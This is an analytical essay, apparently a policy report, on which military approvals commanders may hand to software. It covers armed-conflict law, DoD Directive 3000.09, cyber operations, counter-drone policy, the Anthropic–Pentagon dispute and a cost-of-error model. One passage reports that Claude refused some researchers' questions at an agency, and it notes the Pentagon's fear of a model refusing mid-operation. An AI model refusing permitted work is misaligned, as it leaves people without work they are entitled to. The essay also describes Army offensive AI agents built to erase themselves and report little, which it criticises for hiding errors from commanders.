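On the other reading, one "attack" can cover far more than one shot. A commander who orders a barrage on a trench line makes one decision about hundreds of shells. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that the advantage expected from an attack means the advantage from the attack as a whole. Military practice also supports this reading. Warships have carried the Phalanx gun since about 1980. In automatic mode, it fires at incoming missiles without anyone approving each burst, and hardly anyone argues that this is unlawful.

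Both sides can cite landmines. A mine can explode without a human choosing the victim, and states that have not joined the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, may still use them under restrictions. The convention bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near, but not mines that a soldier detonates on command. Its members therefore banned mines that explode without a human decision, and their need for a new treaty to do so suggests that the older rules did not already require one.

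Two hypothetical orders show how much depends on the class. The first lets software approve, for the next 12 hours, the interception of any rocket or shell heading for a base. A rocket in flight is a military object regardless of what happens around it. The commander can estimate beforehand where debris will fall, and an operator can switch the system off if an airliner strays into the area. The commander can therefore apply all three rules to the whole class before signing the order.

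The second order lets software approve strikes on armed men in a valley for a week. Some of these men may be farmers guarding their animals, and some of the soldiers may have surrendered by Thursday. When the commander gives the order on Monday, she can't know who will be standing near them. She has made a decision, but without the facts the law requires her to weigh.

Averages can hide the same problem. Suppose that a commander's lawyer would accept an expected toll of at most one civilian death for each ammunition truck destroyed. (No treaty sets such a rate.) Software then approves strikes on 19 trucks on empty roads, with an expected toll of 0.1 each, and on one truck beside a market, with an expected toll of 12. The total is 13.9, or about 0.7 per truck. That average is under the limit, although the expected toll at the market is 12 times the limit. Article 51 of the protocol forbids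 an attacker to bombard a town as if several clearly separate military objectives in it were a single one. Averaging the tolls of separate strikes has a similar effect, so it would be strange if the law allowed it. The British declaration doesn't justify the average either, because 20 strikes on different roads over several days are hard to describe as one attack.

The law is better read as requiring a human to decide on an attack while knowing enough to apply the three rules to it. A decision about a class of targets can meet this requirement if even the worst attack the order permits would be lawful. Incoming rockets meet the test, and some military equipment far from civilians may too, but classes of people rarely will. No international court appears to have ruled on the question, and some governments would accept looser classes than these.

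### When a cyber operation counts as an attack

Many cyber operations fall outside these rules because they are not attacks in the legal sense. *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2025), an essay by the Dutch military scholars Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers, sets out two steps for deciding whether the rules apply. The first is to determine whether an armed conflict exists. Pouw and Pijpers think it reasonable to assume that the vast majority of offensive cyber operations happen outside armed conflict, where human rights law and other peacetime rules apply.

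Within an armed conflict, the second step is to ask whether the operation is an "act of violence" under Article 49(1) of the protocol, meaning an act reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Malware that makes a turbine tear itself apart meets the definition, but reading an enemy's email does not. The dispute is over the many cases in between, where a system stops working but nothing physically breaks, or where the attacker deletes data and leaves the machine intact.

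In 2019, France took the broad view that an operation is an attack if the targeted system no longer provides its service, even temporarily and reversibly. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, also counts operations designed to disable a computer or network as attacks. A narrower view requires physical damage or something close to it, such as a loss of function that can be repaired only by replacing parts.

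Carvelli proposed encrypting the programs that run two refineries. In an armed conflict, the French view would treat this as an attack, so somebody would have to verify the target and weigh the harm to civilians. Under the narrowest view of what counts as an attack, it may not be one, because the refineries would run again once the attacker supplied the key. The operation was attractive to delegate because it was reversible, but reversibility doesn't settle whether the law on attacks applies.

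In a Lieber Institute essay, Pouw and Pijpers describe two allied states using the same AI-driven malware, which spreads from military systems into civilian ones with severe consequences. One state calls the operation an attack and applies the full rules. The other calls it an ordinary military operation and considers itself bound only by a general duty of constant care to spare civilians. They warn that uncertainty over what counts as an attack may encourage states to design operations that stay just below that threshold.

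The attack rules, where they apply, are harder to follow in cyberspace. A server may handle military orders and hospital records at once, and it may be hard to tell from its address who uses it. Pouw and Pijpers observe that humans generally stay involved during planning, but their oversight weakens during target selection, execution and monitoring. An automated approver would normally be used in those later phases. Deciding whether an operation is an attack also requires legal judgment, so a commander can't leave it to a yes/no field on the request form. She would do better to have a lawyer classify each type of operation beforehand, and to treat the doubtful types as attacks.

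### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

DoD Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The design of both kinds must let the people who command and operate them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

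The directive doesn't require a human to approve each strike. The US government told the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. A commander could exercise judgment by approving each target, or by deciding where, when and against what kinds of target to activate the weapon. The April 2026 targeting doctrine, in which AI would initiate actions while humans monitor it, fits that wording.

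The directive is stricter about which autonomous weapons the armed forces may build and field. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. A second review is required before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. Each review covers a type of weapon, so an approved system may carry out thousands of engagements without further review by these officials.

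Some systems are exempt from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that meet the directive's conditions.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attack, provided that they engage objects and not people.
- Supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone.

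The exemptions are consistent with the legal test of a class. They cover defensive tasks against objects, where waiting for approval could be fatal and the commander can describe the class well in advance.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber weapons, because it excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". An AI agent built to break into an adversary's network therefore needs no senior review under the directive, while a drone built to hunt tanks by itself does. This is surprising, given that approval of offensive cyber operations is kept at senior levels in practice. The rules on who may approve an operation, chiefly NSPM-13, control the use of such an agent, as does the law of armed conflict where it applies. If a president loosened NSPM-13, the directive would provide no backup control.

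The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the memorandum requires the Secretary of War to update 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. AP reported that the update must account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, and that the memorandum also calls for AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

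The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon had apparently not published a revised directive by early December, though it may have issued one privately, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Meanwhile, the department has moved ahead with the forces that would use such weapons. It wants a new four-star command for drones and robotics to begin operating by October 2027, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A commander who relies on 3000.09 should expect its wording to change, perhaps every year.

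A less prominent Pentagon policy reserves an approval for a human much more plainly. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction on software, in force since 8 September 2026, requires human review and approval of any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions and treats AI-generated code as unverified input. The instruction covers software development, so it probably doesn't apply to a routine firewall block. It would apply to an AI-written change to the code that keeps an automated approver within its limits, because that code is clearly safety-critical.

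### Nuclear weapons

In the United States, only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. An officer below the president cannot delegate that authority to software or to another person unless the president has first delegated it to that officer.

In December 2024, Congress made it US policy, in section 1638 of the annual defence act, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A president can't repeal a statute by memorandum, but this one is mildly worded ("should not") and sets no penalty. It also focuses on the weapons, the validation of orders and the execution of the president's decision, and does not expressly mention the warning systems that inform that decision. A president with minutes to respond to a machine's report of incoming missiles would still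 make the decision, but would base it mostly on information from the machine.

The Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security had gone further on that point, forbidding the removal of the human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. According to Mondaq, NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum under which the framework was issued. It is unclear from public accounts whether another order has kept the prohibition.

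The best-known international commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and provides no means of checking compliance. It still matters that two rivals who agree on little else about military AI affirmed this publicly, because it requires neither to give up an advantage it is known to want.

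### Must a human decide each use of force against a person?

The ICRC, many governments and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots want new international law on autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) summarises the coalition's position as a ban on weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest. The ICRC has sought a similar ban since 2021. In effect, both want a human to decide on every use of force against a person, but would allow some autonomous defence against missiles and other objects.

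Their case rests partly on the difficulty of recognising surrender and injury, and partly on the difficulty of predicting strikes. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know whom it will strike, or when and where, so she can't have judged that strike. They also make a moral argument, which would hold even if the technology improved greatly. When a weapon kills a person because sensor data matched a profile, nobody has considered that person before the death or had the chance to refuse, as soldiers sometimes do. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has said that allowing fully autonomous weapons to kill would cross "a moral red line", and ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urges states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

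Governments on the other side hold that the right degree of human involvement depends on the context. A missile fired at a warship far out at sea presents little risk to civilians, even if it selects the ship by itself, while a remotely piloted strike in a city can kill dozens with a human approving every step. These governments also doubt the value of individual approvals, since an officer who has four seconds and a blurred image may contribute nothing beyond being recorded as the approver. Existing law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks by any weapon. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, has expressed a version of this view, according to AP. He can foresee AI determining which targets to hit, provided that humans are confident "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend".

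The United Kingdom lets the form of human involvement depend on context, with some limits. In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operating parameters beforehand, which is approval by class. The ministry also said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and it promised to keep British nuclear weapons under human political control. In UN discussions up to 2024, Britain argued that existing law was sufficient and did not support a new treaty.

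The contextual side is right that a human signature guarantees little by itself, but its standard of "appropriate" has no minimum. A government could call almost any arrangement appropriate, and nobody could show otherwise. The ban has a clear boundary but would put armies at a disadvantage. A base under assault by hundreds of infantry would need a human decision on each engagement, even if the attackers' own weapons did not. There is little public field data comparing the mistakes humans and automated systems make when approving attacks on people, so neither side can settle the matter with evidence.

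A commander can satisfy both positions by reserving approval of every strike on a person for a human who has the time and information to judge it, though she loses some speed. If she automates those approvals, she is relying on the more permissive reading of the law in the cases where a mistake would be most serious.

### The UN talks in 2026

Most of the diplomacy takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. An expert group was asked to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as its chair put it in a United Nations transcript (2026), so it could draft rules without saying whether they would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

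The treaty's review conference in Geneva then had to decide what to do with that work. WGCU reported that at least 50 states, including France and Germany, wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Washington proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to continue through 2027 and 2028. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the text uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". It also names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, blames Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations.

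Many states support binding rules, but the published counts measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. A News reported that in October 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument, and that more than 95 spoke for a treaty at the Geneva conference, by the coalition's count. A vote for negotiations commits a state to very little, so it does not show that all 163 would join a treaty. The states most often named as opponents include some of those closest to using the weapons.

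No treaty yet specifically reserves approval of strikes on people for a human, and the experts are not due to recommend a legal form until 2028. States frustrated by the delay could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the landmine treaty, which the United States never joined.

### Limits set by an AI company

A supplier can also try to reserve a decision for humans through its contract. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, insisted that the military be free to use it for any purpose the Pentagon deemed lawful. When the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

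Besides its argument from principle, Anthropic holds that AI is not yet reliable enough for safe use in autonomous weapons, and a manufacturer may know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. The Pentagon replies that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may conduct. It also feared that a model might refuse to work during an operation. Both concerns are reasonable, since a supplier can't see the operation or answer for its outcome, and a broader contract would not make the model reliable.

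The courts have split over Hegseth's two designations, which he made under different statutes and Anthropic challenged separately. In August 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim". On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (The Straits Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*).

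The difference lies largely in the statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington majority did not dispute that the first law required a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The majority read the second law as requiring only a reasonable finding of risk, while the dissenting judge thought it required malice too. The majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment.

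Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

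The litigation concerns procurement powers and free speech, and does not settle whether a weapon may lawfully attack without individual human approval. For now, a supplier's limits offer little protection in US military work. NSPM-11 requires contract clauses ensuring that no company can prevent the use of an AI system, and requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A commander should find out what a model will refuse before she builds an approver on it. She should also write her own redlines, since the supplier's may be dropped from the next contract.

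### Which approvals need a human, and how firmly

The table applies to US forces. "Firm" describes how hard a requirement would be to remove, not how well it is enforced.

| Type of approval | Is a human required? | Source of the requirement | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear weapons | Yes, the president | Presidential authority; section 1638 of the 2024 defence act; 2024 US-China statement | Firmest in practice, although the act states a policy and the US-China statement is not binding |
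| Attack on people in an armed conflict | Yes, for the attack; whether for each strike is in dispute | Law of armed conflict | The duties are binding; a separate rule for each strike is only a proposal |
| Attack on military objects in an armed conflict | Yes, but a decision about a narrow class can be enough | Law of armed conflict | Binding, with disagreement over how wide the class may be |
| Interception of missiles or rockets aimed at a crewed base or ship | A human supervises but need not approve each shot | Directive 3000.09 and its exemptions | Policy, with an update overdue |
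| Development and fielding of a new autonomous weapon | Yes, three senior officials at each stage, unless exempt or waived | Directive 3000.09 | Policy, with an update overdue |
| Offensive cyber operation that counts as an attack | Yes, and usually a senior one | Law of armed conflict; NSPM-13 | The law is binding but its threshold is disputed; a president can change the memorandum |
| Offensive cyber operation below that threshold | Yes in current practice, usually a senior one | NSPM-13 and the orders under it | Policy, mostly classified |
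| Hacking of foreign criminal networks by a private company | Yes, two named officials for each operation | Presidential memorandum of August 2026 | Policy |
| AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical Pentagon software | Yes | Pentagon software instruction of August 2026 | Policy, but clearly worded |
| Use of a supplier's model in a fully autonomous weapon | Only if the contract requires it | Supplier's terms | Weak, with litigation continuing |
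| Temporary block of hostile traffic on the military's own network | No general requirement | Local orders, if any | The commander's choice |

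## Choosing which tactical tasks can be approved automatically

After setting aside the reserved decisions, a commander could still lawfully delegate many approvals to software, but many of them would be poor choices. US Army Cyber Command is now sorting its own tasks. According to MeriTalk, Lieutenant General Eubank said the command asks whether to let an agent do a task on its own or whether the task is "still something a human should check". Seven properties of a task help answer that question.

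### Seven criteria

An approval is safer to automate if somebody can reverse the action. Software can reasonably approve suspending a user's account after a suspicious login, because a call to the help desk restores it. It should not approve wiping a laptop reported lost, because the laptop may turn up after the wipe has destroyed the only copy of a report. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* lists vulnerability patching among the functions of IRON, the Army's planned system for automated network defence. Patches can be hard to reverse, because a bad one can stop a computer from starting, and the computer then can't receive a command to undo it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

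The commander also needs to know the worst thing a wrong approval could cause, even if it's unlikely. If software wrongly lets a unit borrow a truck to collect spare parts, the mistake wastes a day. A request to send a supply convoy by a different road involves similar paperwork, but a wrong approval could send the convoy into an ambush. Sometimes the worst outcome depends on how an adversary reacts. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, an opinion column, warns that when one side's AI reacts to the other's, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds. An action that could start such an exchange fails this criterion, however minor it looks.

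The next consideration is how well the software can recognise the target or condition. It can approve opening a gate for a vehicle whose number plate and driver are both on the day's list, but it can't reliably judge whether a driver seems nervous enough to justify a search. Accuracy figures can mislead when the events being detected are rare. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has said that the Army's AI monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity at a success rate of roughly 90 per cent, according to The Vanguard USA. It is unclear what that rate measures. Suppose it means that the software catches 90 per cent of malicious events and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. If one event in 1,000 is malicious, the software will flag 900 malicious events and 99,900 harmless ones in every million, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be real. Panoptic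 Junction's actual false-alarm rate may be far lower, but a commander needs to know it before she lets software act on the alarms.

Automating an approval gains little when a human has time to decide, as with next week's patrol plan. It gains more against ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. Ransomware can encrypt a shared drive while the duty officer is still reading the alert, so it helps to let software approve cutting off the infected machine. Where time is short and the action is serious, the commander can often delegate a smaller approval that gives a human time to decide, such as a ten-minute block while the duty officer reads the evidence. A short deadline makes automated approval more useful, but it does not show that the software will decide well.

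Past performance is a better guide to future performance when the setting is stable. Software could approve radio frequencies on a training range where the same units bring the same equipment every month. The same software would be much less dependable in the first week of a war, when allies are arriving with unfamiliar radios and an adversary is jamming them.

Some actions affect people and equipment other than the target. Ending one user's session on one computer affects almost nobody else, whereas firing a laser at a drone can endanger aircraft. A Cipher Brief column, quoted in Briefly's *Defending the Homeland*, describes a test of a counter-drone laser by US Customs and Border Protection at Fort Bliss, an Army post on the Mexican border. The agency had not coordinated the test with the Federal Aviation Administration, which manages civilian airspace, and the resulting uproar reached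 the White House. Approval software at the post could have missed this problem even if it had checked everything about the drone.

Finally, somebody has to notice when the software is wrong. A clerk wrongly locked out of her email will complain within minutes, but if the software wrongly approves dismissing an alert as a false alarm, nobody may find out until the intruder does damage. By then, the software may have dismissed a hundred more alerts.

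A commander shouldn't combine these criteria into a single score, because a quick, well-recognised action can still have a catastrophic worst case. If a task fails one of the criteria, she can often make it suitable for automatic approval by narrowing it. For example, she could let software approve convoy route changes only between roads that a patrol has cleared that day.

### Comparing errors with delay

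A task that does well on the criteria still has to be worth automating. Let p_a be the error rate of automated approval, p_h the error rate of human approval, L the loss from one error, and D the cost of waiting for a human. An automated approval costs p_a × L on average, and a human one costs p_h × L + D. Delegation therefore pays when

(p_a − p_h)L < D

L and D must be in the same unit, such as an hour of one soldier's work. D includes the time a request waits in the queue, which can be much longer than the time the officer takes to decide it.

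Suppose the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and an officer in 1 per cent, waiting for the officer does 5 units of harm per request, and each error does L units. The software's extra errors then add an average of 0.01L units of harm per request, so delegation does less harm overall if L is below 500. The software can therefore be the better choice for a wide range of minor approvals, even though it is wrong twice as often as the officer.

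That result assumes that each error happens once. If a single flaw, such as a wrong entry in a list, repeats 20 times before anyone stops it, the condition becomes (20 × 2% − 1%)L < 5, or 0.39L < 5. Each error must then cause a loss of less than about 13 units for delegation to be worthwhile. That limit is lower by a factor of nearly 40, even though the software is as accurate as before.

The 2 per cent in the second calculation has to be the chance that a request exposes a new flaw, which testers might estimate from a varied set of cases. The error rate in a log of live decisions would already include the repeats, so multiplying it by 20 would count them twice. The officer can also repeat her mistakes, though she handles fewer requests and may reconsider when she reaches the third one.

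The seven criteria affect different parts of the sum. Poor recognition and an unstable setting raise p_a. A severe worst outcome, an irreversible action and effects beyond the target all raise L. Unnoticed errors raise the number of repeats. Only one of the seven, the time available, affects D.

"Error" here means a wrong approval. If the software escalates every request it cannot approve, a wrong refusal only sends the request to the officer, with the usual delay. If the software's refusals are final, the commander has to count the harm from wrong refusals separately. For instance, refusing a request to isolate a machine may let an infection spread.

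### Losses that the comparison cannot handle

The comparison depends on an accurate average for L, but a rare disaster can account for most of that average without appearing in any test. Suppose that 99 errors in 100 each cause a loss of 10 units and the other causes a loss of 100,000. The true average is about 1,010 units, twice the 500 at which delegation stops being worthwhile. Testers who examined 50 errors would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no 100,000-unit loss. In that case, they would record an average of 10 units and confidently recommend delegation.

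Averaging also means counting gains in some cases as making up for losses in others. This is reasonable for lost working hours, but not when software wrongly approves shooting down an allied aircraft, because no number of hours saved brings back the crew. A reversible error does more harm the longer it lasts, so noticing it can limit the loss, while noticing an irreversible error can only prevent the next one.

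The calculation also fails for unbounded losses, such as the start of a war, because the answer would depend on a tiny difference between two error rates that nobody can measure well. If the software's error rate were even slightly lower than the officer's, the left-hand side would be negative and the calculation would favor delegation however large the loss. If the software's rate were slightly higher, a large enough loss would rule delegation out. An error that occurs once in a million approvals will probably not appear in a test of 10,000.

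These losses need redlines, which are actions the software may never approve. A commander might forbid it to approve isolating the computers in a field hospital, however confident it is that they are infected. The drawback is that one day those computers will be infected and the duty officer will be slow to respond. The commander accepts that delay to rule out an outcome whose harm she cannot honestly quantify.

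### The cost of delay in the counter-drone memo

On 28 September 2026, Pete Hegseth signed a Pentagon memorandum to speed up the use of systems that detect, jam or bring down drones. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system. When tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues.

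Weighing both risks is sound. An office that counts only the accidents it allowed will keep adding checks, because it isn't held responsible for drones that get through while it deliberates. But the memo's reporting rules push officials towards approval. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, while public summaries of the memo mention no matching duty for those who approve one. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". If developers later used those records to build an automated approver, they would have much more data on the risks of refusing than on the risks of approving.

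The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, says that the memo does not change the policies on using counter-drone systems, including those under 10 U.S.C. § 130i, which lets the armed forces act against drones threatening certain sites in the United States. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, describes the memo's targets as administrative bottlenecks in getting equipment into service, such as frequency requests and safety reviews. A base commander therefore can't cite the memo as permission for software to approve jamming a particular drone.

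The Pentagon plans to back Project Spectrum Strike, which its announcement describes as AI-driven software to "coordinate, authorize, and deconflict" the government's use of radio frequencies. Frequency requests suit automated approval fairly well because software can calculate most conflicts between transmitters, and an official can withdraw a frequency that causes trouble. Channels used by aircraft and emergency services would still need a redline.

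### Five tasks compared

The entries in this table are judgments about typical cases, not measurements.

| | Moving a sensor | Isolating an infected computer on one's own network | Jamming a drone | Disrupting a pre-vetted adversary server | Striking a vehicle with people in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible? | Yes, but a missed sighting is lost | Usually, with one command | The jamming is, but a crash is not | Sometimes | No |
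| Worst outcome | An attack that nobody saw coming | Failure of a vital service | Injuries on the ground or a disrupted aircraft | Conflict escalation | Unlawful deaths |
| Recognition | Good | Fair to good | Fair | Good at first, then declining | Poor |
| Time available | Minutes | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Often hours or days | Varies |
| Stable setting? | Fairly | Yes in peacetime, less so under attack | Depends on the place | No | No |
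| Effects beyond the target | Few | Some, if others rely on the machine | Likely near towns and airports | Hard to rule out | Likely |
| Would an error be noticed? | Often not | Quickly | Sometimes | Often not | Perhaps too late |
| Result | Automate, with a minimum level of coverage | Automate for ordinary computers | Automate only in places cleared beforehand | Keep with a human | Keep with a human |

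An operator can always point a camera back where it was, but the camera may miss something important while it is pointed elsewhere. An adversary who works out the approval rules could send a cheap decoy to the north and attack from the south, and every approval in the log would look sensible. The commander can address most of this risk by requiring that another sensor always cover the gap.

Whether software should approve isolating the infected computer depends on which computer it is. Assume the earlier error rates and a loss of five hours from delay, and suppose that wrongly isolating a clerk's laptop wastes four hours of work. That is below the limit of 13 hours, so delegation is worthwhile even if the mistake repeats 20 times. Wrongly isolating a server that 300 people need for two hours wastes 600 hours, which is above the limit of 500 even if it happens once. The commander could let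 software approve isolating the laptop and require it to escalate requests about the server. She also has to consider an adversary who makes healthy machines look infected so that the Army's software shuts down the Army's network.

The time-pressure argument for automatic approval is strongest for jamming drones, and DoD Directive 3000.09 already exempts autonomous weapons that jam objects from senior review. Jamming can still interfere with navigation signals and friendly drones, and a jammed drone may fall on someone. In the United States, the rules are also hard to turn into software. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on guidance signed in December 2025, the department "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria" because it trusts commanders' judgment. Commanders are to consider the "totality of circumstances",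 and unauthorized surveillance can count as a threat. To apply that guidance, an automated approver would need either a model's judgment or specific conditions, which the department chose not to write. On a remote overseas base with no civilian air traffic and a list of friendly drones, a commander could write those conditions herself.

Vetting an adversary's server in advance can help a system recognise it as a target, but the result goes out of date. The owner may rent the server to a hospital the following week, or an intelligence agency may break into it and want it left alone. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a document from ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army programme for mainly offensive AI agents, in which "neutralizing" a target can mean disabling it temporarily, disabling it completely or deleting the threat from it. A commander who meant to allow only temporary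 disruption would have to rule out the other two. Help Net Security adds that the agents are meant to report back as little as possible and to erase themselves afterwards. Stealth may require this, but it also removes most of the evidence the commander would need to detect an error.

The agent's route matters as well as its target. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* includes a question from Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company. He asked whether an agent might pass through an American water utility because the adversary had hidden its control system there, and bring the utility down on the way. The commander can't learn about that risk by vetting the server. Software could still check whether the vetting is current and block the request if it isn't, since a wrong block only causes a delay. The decision to attack should stay with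 someone who has the authority and the facts.

The decision about the vehicle with people in it fails nearly every part of this test, and there are also legal reasons to reserve it for a human. William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, described the recognition problem in a comment that Tom's Hardware also carries. He said that armies trust a 19-year-old Marine corporal with live ammunition partly because he knows enough about the world to think "I probably shouldn't do that", and that current public AI technology lacks this knowledge. Urgency doesn't justify automatic approval either, because when a car speeds towards a checkpoint, the soldiers there can decide for themselves and a remote approval wouldn't help them.

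### Why one's own network comes first

Defending one's own network is usually the first candidate for automated approval, because a commander has advantages there that she has almost nowhere else. She already has the authority to act, and her staff have a list of the machines and know roughly what each one does. They can reverse most actions and keep complete records, and users tell them when something breaks.

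The Army explored this use in an exercise on 27 April 2026. Fourteen executives from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike came to the Pentagon for half a day, according to *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, an Army release reprinted by EIN Presswire. In the scenario described by Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has become a cyber war in 2027. An adversary uses AI to send repeated waves of attacks that adapt to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders can respond. Officials told reporters that the exercise was about securing the Army's networks, not attacking anyone else's, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026).

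Afterwards Pugh asked whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation, since the Army might accept more risk under heavy attack than in peacetime. Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". The exercise can't show how much risk to accept in each situation, because it was a seminar in which executives made suggestions and answered questions. Nobody ran the attacks, so it produced no error rates. Some of the companies sell defensive tools of the kind they were discussing.

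A continuum based only on urgency would be dangerous, because war also changes how often the software and the officer make mistakes. Suppose D, the loss from waiting, rises tenfold under attack, from 5 units to 50. If the software still made errors at the peacetime rate, delegation would be worthwhile as long as a mistake lost no more than 5,000 units. But the adversary in the scenario keeps adapting, so the software will face cases unlike those in its tests. If its error rate rises from 2 to 12 per cent while the officer's stays at 1 per cent, the limit is about 455 units, slightly lower than in peacetime. The officer would probably make more mistakes too, which would raise the limit again. The commander needs some estimate of all three changes before she grants the software more authority in an emergency.

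Almost all of the commander's advantages weaken when an action reaches someone else's network. She has no reliable list of the machines there, and the undo command may not work. If the action cuts off a clinic, its staff won't know whom to call. A foreign government may see the action as the start of something larger, and the commander may need permission from someone much more senior. Pugh has said that the Army also wants agents that lure attackers away from its most valuable systems. A decoy server stays inside the Army's own network, but software that followed the intruder back to his computer would not, even if an official called both defence.

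The boundary of a commander's own network is less clear than it looks on a network diagram. A military network may run partly on a company's computers, and allies may depend on a service the commander considers hers. For approval purposes, her own network is best defined as the machines whose users can contact her staff and whose settings her staff can restore.

### Is the tactical level the best place for automation, or the worst?

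Officers who face fast attacks tend to think autonomy should be greatest at the tactical level, where time is shortest. Eubank told reporters after the April exercise that it was unrealistic to tell people to "patch faster", and asked how AI could free defenders from the limits of human speed. On this view, a sergeant defending a network under attack can't wait for a human decision the way a general planning next year's campaign can.

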